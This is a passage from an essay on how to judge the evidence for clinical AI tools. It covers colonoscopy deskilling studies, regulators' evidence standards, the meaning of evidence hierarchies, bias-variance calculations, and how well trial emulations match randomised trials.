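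Confounding by indication is a minor threat here, since nobody referred patients according to how a doctor's skills might change. But this is a before-after study, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the middle of it, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment for age used only two groups, split at 60, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors hurried.

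With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. If doctors had only grown careless when working without AI, examinations with AI should have done at least as well as the old ones. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill too large for the software to offset, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

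Budzyń and colleagues infer that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares AI days with other days will exaggerate the benefit, because its comparison group is no longer normal care. In Poland, the rate was 2.9 points higher on AI days than on other days, but both were below the earlier rate. An investigator who looked only at the randomised comparison would have missed this possibility.

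In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. The odds of finding one were 7% lower afterwards, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The seven less experienced doctors found more with the software and, after adjustment, returned to about their starting level without it.

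This is reassuring but doesn't contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were switching between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software goes. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have come to rely on it. (Pedersen and colleagues call their study a trial, and since doctors used the software in a planned order it probably counts as experimental. It has no comparison group, however, and the main comparison is still between earlier and later colonoscopies, as in Poland.)

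Other evidence is mixed in quality. Pedersen and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, hiding a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but they studied only six endoscopists, and learning a skill is different from keeping one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

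Investigators could settle the matter with a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then compares their unaided detection. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 colonoscopies per group, and more to allow for differences between doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Matching the study to the question therefore can't mean assigning every harm to observational research. Trials can detect a drop of 6 percentage points in a common outcome, even though most can't detect fatal allergies that occur at a rate of 1 in 5,000.

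### What public bodies accept

Public bodies in Britain, Germany and the United States all match the evidence they seek to the decision they face, though in different ways.

NICE developed its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) with the health service and public health officials, and last updated it in August 2022. The framework sorts tools by purpose into three tiers. Software that only helps a service run is in the lowest tier, while tools that diagnose, treat or guide clinical decisions, such as the sepsis alert, are in the highest and need the most evidence. NICE asks for evidence of performance relevant to the tool's purpose and economic evidence in proportion to the financial risk. The 2022 version also covers design and deployment. In it, NICE asks for evidence that a tool is effective and, separately, for evidence that the benefits appear in practice,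 which is close to Cartwright's distinction.

However, the framework isn't mandatory, and the recent changes have been to the processes around it. Healthcare Management's *NICE expands HealthTech evaluations* reports that NICE is widening its programme of evaluating devices and digital tools, and that it consulted on new methods until 22 October 2025. Suppliers to the health service also face separate checks, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that a version with fewer questions, more closely aligned with NICE, replaced the old one on 6 April 2026. These checks cover areas such as clinical safety and data security, so a supplier can pass them without showing that patients do better.

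Germany's DiGA ("digital health applications") scheme has more legal force. Once the federal device regulator lists an app, doctors can prescribe it and public insurers must pay for it. The scheme opened in 2020 to devices in the two lowest European risk classes, I and IIa. Their makers must show a medical benefit or an improvement in how care works for the patient, using a comparative study. The study can be retrospective, and an app can be listed provisionally while its maker collects the evidence. A 2024 law admitted class IIb devices, where a fault could do more serious harm, but only if a prospective comparative study shows a medical benefit. From 2026, the same law requires at least 20% of an app's price to depend on measured results.

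In this scheme, the risk class sets a minimum standard for the study, so the scheme partly ranks studies by design. But it separates prospective from retrospective studies, and doesn't require randomisation even in class IIb. The scheme also excludes much of clinical AI, such as hospital sepsis alerts, because it covers only apps that patients use, alone or with a clinician.

The FDA goes furthest towards judging each case separately. Its *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) replaced guidance from 2017. Real-world evidence comes from data collected in routine care, such as health records and insurance claims. Under the new guidance, which isn't binding, reviewers decide whether the data are good enough for each decision. The guidance doesn't assign a type of study to each risk class. According to Eglovitch's *FDA loosens restrictions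 on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* (2025), the main change is that the agency will accept such evidence without requiring identifiable data on each patient, and will weigh its strength one application at a time.

Companies can now use large databases that hold no names, which should help with rare harms. But reviewers will find it harder to trace a doubtful record back to a patient's notes. This matters most for claims of benefit, which depend heavily on how well the analyst measured the confounders. Nobody outside the agency can tell beforehand what evidence will be good enough, whereas a German manufacturer can at least read the minimum standard in advance.

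### Who chooses the question?

People who rank evidence by study design object that a vendor with a weak study can always find a question that it fits. The vendor can describe an alert that had no effect on deaths as a tool for "supporting timely review", or present a before-after study as evidence of "real-world effectiveness" even though the confounding remains. They also argue that a study's result has to be correct for its own patients before it is worth asking whether it holds for others.

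Barton (2000), in *Which clinical studies provide the best evidence?*, argues that the best randomised trial still beats the best observational study. Most advocates of matching would agree when the question is about average benefit. The disagreement is about what to do when there is no good trial. *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* argues that replacing trials with database studies lets doctors act as if they already knew the answer, and that by the time the statistics arrive, the unproven treatment is too widely used to control. Sepsis alerts in hundreds of hospitals are a fair example.

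*History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes how governments and insurers spent heavily on bonuses for doctors who met targets, and how the scheme spread despite discouraging evidence. It partly blames weak study designs and statistical methods that claim to "correct" for plain differences between groups that existed from the start. Whoever commissioned those studies could have defended them as suited to the question, since policymakers wanted to know how the bonuses worked in practice.

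This is a serious objection to how people use the matching view, but a weaker one to the view itself. Black and Vandenbroucke both give conditions for trusting an observational study, and most before-after studies of AI tools would fail Vandenbroucke's test of whether the main confounders can be listed, measured and controlled. But a vendor's sales team has no reason to apply that test, and a buyer will find it much harder to apply than a rule requiring a trial.

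A hospital can avoid misreading a vendor's evidence by listing its questions before seeing it, and by leaving the answer blank wherever no adequate study exists. The hospital could then use a before-after study to answer whether staff use an alert, but not whether the alert affects deaths. For most AI devices on the American market, the answer about deaths would stay blank.

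## What a higher rank means when studies differ in quality

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a sepsis alert prevents deaths, and finds a sloppy randomised trial and a careful observational study. A grade based on study type favours the trial before anyone has compared the two. This is sound only if studies of different types are about equally well designed and conducted (the equal-quality assumption). The philosopher Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, points out that people who argue about such rankings seldom explain what "ranks above" means, and sets out four possible meanings.

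### Four meanings of "ranks above"

On a strict reading, any study of the higher type gives stronger evidence than any study of the lower type. The Taiwanese trial of software that reads heart tracings would then count for more than the 19-hospital study of an alert for deteriorating patients, even though the trial's investigators redefined their main outcome after registering it. On an even stricter reading, one trial outweighs any number of observational studies. Jerkert compares this to the order of words in a dictionary, where the first letter takes priority over all the later ones.

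Jerkert rejects this reading because studies of both types vary so much in how well they are run. Randomisation would have to make up for every other fault a trial could have, and Jerkert knows of no convincing argument that it does. The strict rule may still suit clinicians with very little time to read. One handbook of evidence-based medicine advised them to skip any study that wasn't randomised. Many of GRASP's users are just as short of time, but the researchers who assign its grades have time to read the studies.

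A weaker meaning is that a trial gives stronger evidence than an observational study when all else is equal. For example, two studies might each introduce the same alert ward by ward in ten hospitals, with the same kinds of patients, and count deaths. If one study sets the order of the wards by coin toss and the other lets managers choose it, the first clearly gives stronger evidence. Jerkert objects that real studies rarely match this closely, because trials usually have strict eligibility rules and observational studies usually don't. In clinical AI, the Kenyan trial of a language model measured treatment failure in primary care, while the COMPOSER study counted deaths in emergency departments. It is also hard to imagine an expert panel's report that matches a trial in everything except its type.

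That objection works against ranking finished studies, but "all else equal" still makes sense when someone is planning a study. A hospital about to introduce an alert can keep everything else the same and choose whether a coin toss or its managers decide who gets it.

Jerkert finds the remaining two meanings more credible, because both allow some observational studies to be better than some trials. One is that the typical trial gives better evidence than the typical observational study. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a review, rated 25 of 32 non-randomised studies at serious or critical risk of bias and the other seven at moderate risk. All eight randomised trials raised concerns, and five had at least one outcome at high risk, mostly because of selective reporting or the way investigators measured the outcome. The review used a different checklist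 for each type of study, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. But some of the seven non-randomised studies at moderate risk may well be more trustworthy than the five trials with a high-risk outcome.

The other credible meaning is that the best feasible trial, perhaps with 100 randomised wards and a complete count of deaths, would give stronger evidence than the best feasible observational study. In a softer version, any trial that is good enough gives stronger evidence than any observational study, but somebody has to define "good enough".

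Jerkert thinks "typically stronger" fits GRADE best because GRADE users can move evidence up or down from its starting level. If the starting levels described ideal studies, users would only need to move evidence down.

These two meanings can produce opposite rankings. If most trials of health chatbots enrolled a few dozen people for two weeks, while most observational studies covered whole health systems, trials could be stronger ideally but weaker typically. The 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed ranged in size from 20 participants to 288,832 clinical interactions, so readers can infer little about a study's size from knowing that it is a trial.

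### What GRASP has to assume

When GRASP grades one tool A1 and another A2, it ranks the particular studies behind those grades. Only the strictest meaning of a higher rank supports this directly. The other meanings support it only if the studies are matched, typical or close to ideal, and the equal-quality assumption supplies that premise.

Ranking studies by type without assessing the quality of each one can place a weaker study above a stronger one. Suppose strength of evidence could be measured and followed a bell curve with the same spread for each type of study, and that the average trial was one standard deviation stronger than the average observational study. A randomly chosen trial would still be weaker than a randomly chosen observational study about a quarter of the time.

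Khalifa and colleagues come close to stating the condition when they explain the order. They put "high quality" experimental studies above "well-designed" cohort and case-control studies, which is roughly Jerkert's "good enough" version. But their definitions of A1 and A2 mention only the type of study. The Modified Early Warning Score, a simple score for spotting patients who are getting worse, was graded A2 based on three favourable before-after studies, although a fourth found no benefit. The alert in the much stronger 19-hospital study could get the same grade.

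### Bias and chance together

A study's estimate can miss the truth because of bias, which would push every repeat of the study in the same direction, and because of chance, which would push each repeat by a different amount. The standard error is the typical size of the chance part. To combine the two, statisticians square the total error and average it over many imagined repeats. Chance errors average out to zero, so the term that multiplies bias by chance disappears, leaving:

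root mean square error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose 10% of patients die. In a trial with 200 patients per group, the standard error of the difference in death rates is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 3 percentage points. An observational study with 20,000 patients per group has a standard error of 0.3 points, but suppose confounding biases its estimate by 1 point in the alert's favour.

| | Small trial | Large observational study | Large trial |
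|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per group | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Bias (points) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Typical error (points) | 3.0 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| 95% interval (points) | ±5.9 | ±0.6 | ±0.8 |
| Intervals that contain the true effect | 95% | About 8% | 95% |

People who want to judge each study on its quality can point out that, given the typical errors, the observational study's estimate would be closer to the truth than the small trial's about three times in four. If the alert prevented one death per hundred patients, more than a third of such small trials would find more deaths with the alert than without it. Only about 6% would reach statistical significance, barely more than if the alert did nothing.

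People who rank studies by design can cite the confidence intervals as support. The small trial's interval is wide but contains the true effect as often as it should, while the observational study's interval is ten times narrower and usually misses it. If the alert did nothing, more than nine in ten such observational studies would still report a statistically significant benefit. The 1-point bias is also an assumption, and nobody running the study would know the real figure. If the bias were 3 points, the observational study would do no better than the small trial.

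The large trial does better than both. A trial with about 1,650 patients per group would match the observational study's typical error with a twelfth of the patients, and the trial's interval would be valid. Investigators who randomise wards instead of patients need more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The calculation therefore supports large trials, but not ranking every trial above every observational study.

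### Flaws in the conduct of trials

The table gives the trials a bias of zero, which is right only if the investigators ran them well. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined 24 studies that measured how much particular flaws shift trial results. Most of these studies compared flawed trials with sound trials of similar treatments. They usually reported a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio of 0.90 means that flawed trials made the treatment look 10% better, in terms of odds. The last column below converts each ratio into percentage points, assuming a tool with no effect and a bad outcome that affects 10% of patients.

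| Flaw | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Apparent effect of a useless tool |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unclear method of randomising | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) | 0.6 points of benefit |
| Poor or unclear concealment | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) | 0.9 points of benefit |
| "Modified" intention-to-treat analysis | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.94) | 1.8 points of benefit |
| More than 20% of patients lost | 1.07 (0.92 to 1.25) | 0.6 points of harm |
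| Patients analysed in the group they switched to | 0.89 (0.61 to 1.31) | 1.0 point of benefit |
| Selective reporting | 0.71 (0.43 to 1.19) | 2.7 points of benefit |

Only the first three intervals exclude 1, and the figure for modified intention-to-treat comes from a single study. The two studies of selective reporting disagreed sharply. But a bias of around 1 point is about what the example assumed for the observational study. A trial with 10,000 patients per group and a 0.9-point bias would have a typical error of about 1.0 point, so poor conduct could eliminate its whole advantage over the observational study.

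Concealment is broken when the person enrolling patients can predict which group the next one will join. A doctor who can see that the next patient will get the alert may hold back a frail one. Page and colleagues found that this flaw had little effect on deaths (ratio 1.02) and its largest effect on outcomes that need judgement (0.80).

Earlier estimates were larger. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, a paper on physical therapy trials, cites research in which poor allocation concealment exaggerated effects by 18% on average. It also cites Pildal and colleagues, who found that two-thirds of meta-analysis conclusions lost support when only well-concealed trials were kept. Some of that loss must come from having fewer patients, which widens confidence intervals even without bias.

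Other evidence suggests that poor randomisation does not consistently distort results. A 2011 Cochrane review found no significant average difference between the results of adequately and inadequately randomised trials, and proposed that poor randomisation shifts results in unpredictable directions. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) objects that no result could count against that claim. It can be partially tested, though, because unpredictable shifts should make the results of flawed trials more scattered. Page and colleagues found only one research project that had measured this. The extra scatter was small, at roughly 6% in the odds ratios, for both poor randomisation and poor concealment.

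How analysts handle drop-outs may matter more than how many there are. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a Spanish trial of a chatbot for quitting smoking, with 240 smokers. Among those who followed the protocol, 64.7% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking after a year, compared with 40.0% of the comparison group. Among everyone randomised, the figures were 27.5% and 15.0%. The chatbot's benefit was therefore about 25 percentage points in the first analysis and 12.5 in the second. If the same people counted as quitters in both analyses, the first included only about 40% of participants.

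**Contamination** happens when the comparison group gets some of the tool's benefit. Suppose an alert cuts deaths from 12% to 10%, but nurses become equally watchful with half of the comparison patients, whose alerts are withheld. The comparison group's death rate falls to 11%, and the trial measures only half of the benefit. A flawed trial can therefore underestimate a good tool. Page and colleagues' closest measure of this is their estimate for patients who switched groups, which comes from 12 meta-analyses in critical care. Its interval is too wide to show even the direction of the bias.

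In 12 of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, the comparator was weak because the comparison group got nothing or went on a waiting list. A trial in 368 Americans at risk of diabetes used a harder test, comparing an AI lifestyle programme with human coaches. About 32% of each group met the trial's combined goal. The same programme might well have looked successful against a waiting list. The reviewers classed this result as neutral, although the trial was designed to show only that the AI was no worse. In a similar trial, AI-supported therapy for back pain matched telephone therapy with about half the therapist time, and the reviewers classed that result as positive.

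A **surrogate outcome** is a measure that stands in for patients' health. In the trial with 288,832 clinical interactions, an AI system found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts and later measures of care quality did not significantly improve. In another trial, software cut the time doctors spent reviewing the charts of children with asthma from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but asthma attacks did not change significantly.

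Ceccarelli and colleagues rated the trial of missing diagnoses at low risk of bias. A trial with a weak comparator or a surrogate outcome can still give an unbiased answer, but to a question that matters less to patients. Page and colleagues therefore have no figure for either weakness. A hospital that asks only for a trial at low risk of bias could still buy a tool that makes no difference to its patients.

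### Combining a trial with an observational study

A hospital with both the small trial and the large observational study would like to use both. Jerkert argues that a hierarchy is little help here, because knowing that ideal trials are better than ideal observational studies doesn't settle whether a trial with some biases is better than an observational study with others. Ranking the trial first also doesn't determine how much weight each study should get. If the hospital knew the size of the observational study's bias but not its direction, the best average would give that study 89% of the weight for a bias of about 1 point and 26% for a bias of about 5 points.

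Analysts can try to estimate the bias by comparing the two results, but Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* why this is hard. The difference between two independent results contains the chance error of both, so it is at least as uncertain as the trial result alone. In the example, the difference would have to reach 5.9 points to be statistically significant, so even a 5-point bias would usually go undetected.

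Oberst and colleagues show that every method of combining the two results has a level of bias beyond which it does worse than the trial alone. The crudest method, which weights studies by their precision and ignores bias, would give the observational study 99% of the weight here, and its error would grow with the bias without limit. More cautious methods limit the error, but Oberst and colleagues still warn that combining the results may be unwise if the bias is likely to be large.

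Adding more observational studies doesn't solve the problem either. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* that the average of many such studies approaches the true effect plus the average bias, and nothing in those studies separates the two. They prove that if analysts know nothing about the bias, their best estimate is the trial's result, however many observational studies they add. Gerber, Green and Kaplan first made this argument in 2004. The extra studies would help if their biases cancelled out on average, but there is usually no reason to expect that. For example, doctors who act on alerts more readily for robust patients would bias every such study in the same direction.

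Estimating the average bias from the same observational studies makes matters worse, because analysts become more confident in the trial's estimate without any new information. The estimate doesn't change, but its calculated uncertainty shrinks.

This would be a strong argument for trials if the bias could take any value, but we always know some limits on it. With a 10% death rate, for example, an alert can't appear to prevent more than 10 deaths per hundred patients. *RCTs versus observational research*, a reply to Gerber and colleagues, objects instead that their model counts the main weakness of observational studies, unrecorded confounders, but not the main weakness of experiments, which is that results may not hold elsewhere. In the earlier example of wards with hourly and eight-hourly checks, even a perfect trial was wrong by 2.9 points for the buyer's hospital. An observational study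 at that hospital would have avoided this error, though it could still have been confounded.

### What to report alongside a grade

To compare studies without assuming they are equal in quality, readers would need to know the size and uncertainty of each study's effect, the probable direction and size of its bias, what the investigators compared the tool with, and whether they measured patients' health or a surrogate. For a trial, readers would also need to know how the investigators concealed the allocation, how many patients were lost to follow-up and which patients were analysed. GRADE's users report much of this. Readers learn less from GRASP's labels of strong, medium and weak, because these partly reflect the journal and the size of the team.

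The likely bias of an observational study is the hardest item to supply, and expert opinion may not be enough. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a paper on vaccine safety, reports that in its authors' experience people severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. The paper measures bias by running falsification tests on many negative controls, which are outcomes unrelated to the vaccine. For a flu vaccine it used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. *Objective study validity diagnostics* recommends using the spread of such results to judge whether a study is sound and to correct its estimate and interval.

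Wu and colleagues prove that a similar method makes observational studies useful again. Their calibration studies apply the same observational design to something known to have no effect. Hospitals that run an alert silently before launch could do this with little extra effort by comparing deaths before and after the silent period began. Nobody sees the alert's scores during that period, so the alert can't have caused any change in deaths.

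Suppose the small trial and the large observational study both find 2 fewer deaths per hundred patients with the alert. Suppose also that calibration studies have estimated that the observational design overstates the alert's benefit by an average of 1 death per hundred patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A useful report might then look like this.

| | Small trial | Large observational study |
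|---|---|---|
| Result (deaths per hundred) | 2.0 fewer | 2.0 fewer |
| 95% interval, chance only | 7.9 fewer to 3.9 more | 2.6 to 1.4 fewer |
| Likely bias | Small: allocation concealed, few patients lost | About 1 point in the alert's favour |
| Corrected result | 2.0 fewer | 1.0 fewer |
| 95% interval, chance and bias | 7.9 fewer to 3.9 more | 2.1 fewer to 0.1 more |
| Compared with | Usual care | Usual care |

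After correction, the observational study no longer shows a clear benefit, but it still narrows the range far more than the trial does.

The correction works only if the controls share the study's bias. Frailty affects deaths much more than bruised toes, so using minor injuries as controls could make a badly confounded study of deaths look unbiased. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* tested the method on simulated data and found that it usually reduced bias and made the confidence intervals contain the true effect more often. The method worked best against unmeasured confounders, and it improved the intervals less when the controls were poorly chosen.

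Intervals that allow for bias can also be very wide. *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* estimated the bias from 44 trials of development programmes in which not everyone followed their assigned treatment. It concluded that even an infinitely large observational study could reliably detect only effects of more than 0.3 standard deviations. If 10% of patients die, that would be 9 percentage points, or nearly all of the deaths. The figure may be much too high for hospitals, because people who choose to join a development programme may differ from those who don't far more than patients differ between two wards. Checking this would require similar calibrations on clinical AI tools.

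## Whether observational studies reach the same answers as trials

Researchers can estimate the size of the bias in observational studies by comparing their results with those of trials of the same treatments. They have done this often for drugs, but much less often for clinical AI tools.

### The average across medicine

*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 39 systematic reviews and eight overviews of reviews that compared trials with observational studies on the same questions. Thirty-four of them had usable figures, from 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies. For each of the 34, Toews and colleagues divided the effect in the trials by the effect in the observational studies, so a ratio of 1 means perfect agreement.

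The average ratio of trial estimates to observational estimates was 1.08 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.15). Outcomes were expressed as bad events, so treatments tended to look slightly better in observational studies. If observational studies put the relative risk of death with some treatment at 0.80, trials would put it at about 0.86 on average. A gap that small would change few decisions, but it doesn't establish that the two designs are interchangeable.

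A hospital buying a sepsis alert needs an accurate estimate of that tool's effect, but the average ratio of observational to trial estimates can be close to 1 even if every observational study is badly wrong. Suppose observational studies overstate the effect of half of all tools by a factor of 1.3 and understate the effect of the other half by the same factor. The errors cancel, so the average ratio is 1 even though every study is off by a factor of 1.3.

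Toews and colleagues found signs of such a spread. Their prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio for a new question would fall, runs from 0.81 to 1.44. If observational studies found a relative risk of 0.80, trials might therefore find anything from 0.65, a large benefit, to 1.15, a harm. In 10 of the 28 pairs of results they could plot, the two designs probably found effects in opposite directions. The confidence intervals overlapped in all 28 pairs, but wide intervals can easily overlap even when the estimates differ.

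Even this range is probably too narrow for single studies, because most of the 34 ratios compare averages over many studies, whose errors will have partly cancelled out. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reports the same pattern across 29 reviews of drugs. Results didn't differ significantly between the designs on average, but 43.2% of comparisons had what the paper calls "extreme" differences. In 17.6%, the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

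Toews and colleagues also looked for factors that predicted disagreement, but found only hints. The ratio was 1.12 for drugs and 1.06 for other treatments. It was 1.11 in reviews whose studies varied a lot from one another and 1.06 in reviews whose studies varied less. The ratio was closer to 1 where the observational studies had used propensity scores (1.00) than where they hadn't (1.07), but the interval around the 1.00 runs from 0.86 to 1.17, so the scores may have made no difference.

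That list leaves out the obvious predictor, the studies' risk of bias. About 60% of the reviews hadn't assessed it or hadn't used a validated tool to do so. We therefore can't tell from these data whether careful observational studies agree with trials more often than careless ones do, which a hospital considering a careful study would want to know. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their main result as low.

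Whether the observational study or the trial comes out first may also matter. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 questions on which observational studies of routine records were published before the trials. Those studies markedly overstated the benefit, with a ratio for deaths of 1.31 (interval 1.03 to 1.65). An analyst who already knows the trial's result may unintentionally choose the method that reproduces it. For clinical AI the observational study usually comes first, so 1.31 may be a better guide than 1.08, though it rests on only 16 comparisons.

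### Trial emulation

One reason observational studies and trials disagree is that researchers often use them to answer different questions. In trial emulation, analysts try to prevent this by first writing the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would start, and which outcome they would count. They then look in existing records for patients who fit this protocol, and adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients.

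Mistakes in setting the start of follow-up can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the imagined sepsis alert is useless and fires for 1,000 patients. Twenty of them die within the first hour, before anyone can respond to the page. Nurses respond promptly for half of the other 980, and 10% of patients die in each half.

| | Prompt response | No prompt response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 490 | 510 |
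| Deaths in the first hour | 0 | 20 |
| Later deaths | 49 | 49 |
| Death rate | 10.0% | 13.5% |

The alert appears to save 3.5 lives per hundred patients because a patient had to survive long enough to get a prompt response. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It can't arise in a trial, because follow-up starts at randomisation in both groups. A researcher emulating a trial would copy this by starting follow-up when the alert fires and comparing only patients who were still alive an hour later.

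Wang and colleagues cite one review that found immortal time bias in 57% of the observational studies it examined. They also describe a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation agreed with the trial, with hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, while conventional analyses that let in this kind of bias pointed the other way. (A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups.)

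Emulation removes mistakes that analysts make themselves, but unrecorded differences such as frailty can still confound the result.

### Thirty-two drug trials in insurance records

The largest single test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to emulate 32 drug trials using three US insurance claims databases. The team chose trials whose drugs, outcomes and main confounders should be visible in claims, registered each protocol before looking at any results, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

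Across all the trials, the correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. For 16 trials that the team judged it had emulated closely, the correlation was 0.93. (Slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) give 0.80 and 0.94, and cite the same paper.)

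| | All 32 trials | 16 close emulations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

A correlation can overstate how well emulations agree with trials. It can be high even if every emulation is too optimistic by the same amount, and a few drugs with very large effects can raise it. When Wang and Schneeweiss removed one or two possible outliers, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86. The average error was close to zero, but for a single drug the emulation's hazard ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about a third below the trial's to nearly half above it, and most worthwhile drug effects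 are smaller than that.

Still, statistical adjustment clearly made a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 0.87. The unadjusted claims data gave 0.57, which would have made the drug look far more effective than it was in the trial. After matching, the claims data gave 0.82.

### Why some emulations failed

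Three of the trials started treatment in hospital after a heart attack or similar emergency, but insurance claims don't record drugs given to inpatients. The observational studies emulating them therefore had to start follow-up at the first prescription after discharge. This left out everybody who died in hospital and the early days of treatment, when much of the benefit seems to have occurred.

Other failures came from differences between the patients who took each drug. SAVOR-TIMI compared a newer diabetes drug with a placebo and found no effect on the heart (hazard ratio 1.00). Patients don't get placebos in ordinary care, so the emulation compared the newer drug with an older, much cheaper one. Its hazard ratio was 0.81, probably because the patients on the expensive drug were better off in ways that claims data don't capture.

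Sometimes the trial departed from ordinary care. IMPACT found fewer flare-ups of chronic lung disease with a triple inhaler than with a double one (ratio 0.85), while the emulation found more (1.13). Patients in the trial had to stop their usual inhalers on the day of randomisation, which can cause flare-ups in people who were doing well on them. Doctors wouldn't ordinarily do that to a stable patient, so the trial and the emulation measured different things. The emulation may still have been wrong about its own question, because sicker patients may have been more likely to get the triple inhaler.

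Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, examined how much of the disagreement such mismatches could explain. In 29 of the pairs, the gaps between trial and emulation were about 1.9 times as wide as chance would produce. After they accounted for three features (starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier treatment at randomisation, and effects that take a long time to appear), almost no variation beyond chance remained.

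The three features were picked from ten candidates with only 29 data points, which makes a good fit easy to find. If this result held up, it would leave little of the disagreement for confounding to explain. Wang and colleagues later looked for the same features in 106 pairs of trials and emulations, and their best model explained only about a tenth of the variation. Delayed effects were still associated with disagreement, but stopping earlier treatment was not.

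People also tend to underestimate how much chance affects whether an observational study matches a trial. Two sister trials tested the same anticoagulant, one in patients with clots in the legs and the other in patients with clots in the lungs. The hazard ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, both with wide intervals. The observational emulations of these trials gave 0.75 and 0.67. The second emulation counts as a failure because it didn't match its trial, but its estimate may well be closer to the truth than the trial's.

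RCT-DUPLICATE also ran falsification tests on 35 control outcomes whose answers were already known, and 83% came out as expected. Of the six emulations with a failed check, five still agreed well with their trials. A failed check was evidently a poor guide to whether the main result was wrong, but there were too few failures to show that the checks are useless.

### How far to trust the 0.93

Wang and Schneeweiss defined a close emulation after the results were known, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their criteria are sensible, and somebody who had never seen the results might have chosen similar ones. But there are many sensible criteria, and people who know which emulations failed will tend to think of the ones that separate the failures from the successes.

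Predicting trials before they report is a fairer test, and the team has registered predictions for seven. By April 2026 six had results, according to the Duke-Margolis slides, and four of the predictions differed from the trial result by no more than chance would explain. One of the two misses was a trial that the team hadn't been able to emulate closely. The other was COBRRA-VTE, which it had emulated closely. That trial compared bleeding on two anticoagulants and found a ratio of 0.44, against a predicted 0.67. The prediction was right about which drug caused less bleeding but substantially underestimated the difference. One of the four successes is weak evidence, because that trial stopped early and its interval, from 0.59 to 2.79, was wide enough to be consistent with almost any prediction.

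Wang and colleagues partly tested the same definition of closeness on new data by applying it to a much wider set of studies. The correlation was 0.58 across all 106 pairs and 0.83 across the 62 close ones. Copying a trial closely therefore does seem to help, and an average team probably achieves a correlation nearer to 0.58 than to RCT-DUPLICATE's 0.82. Even 0.58 may be too high, because the emulators generally knew the trial's result in advance. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, so some failed attempts may also never have been published.

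### Why AI tools are harder to copy

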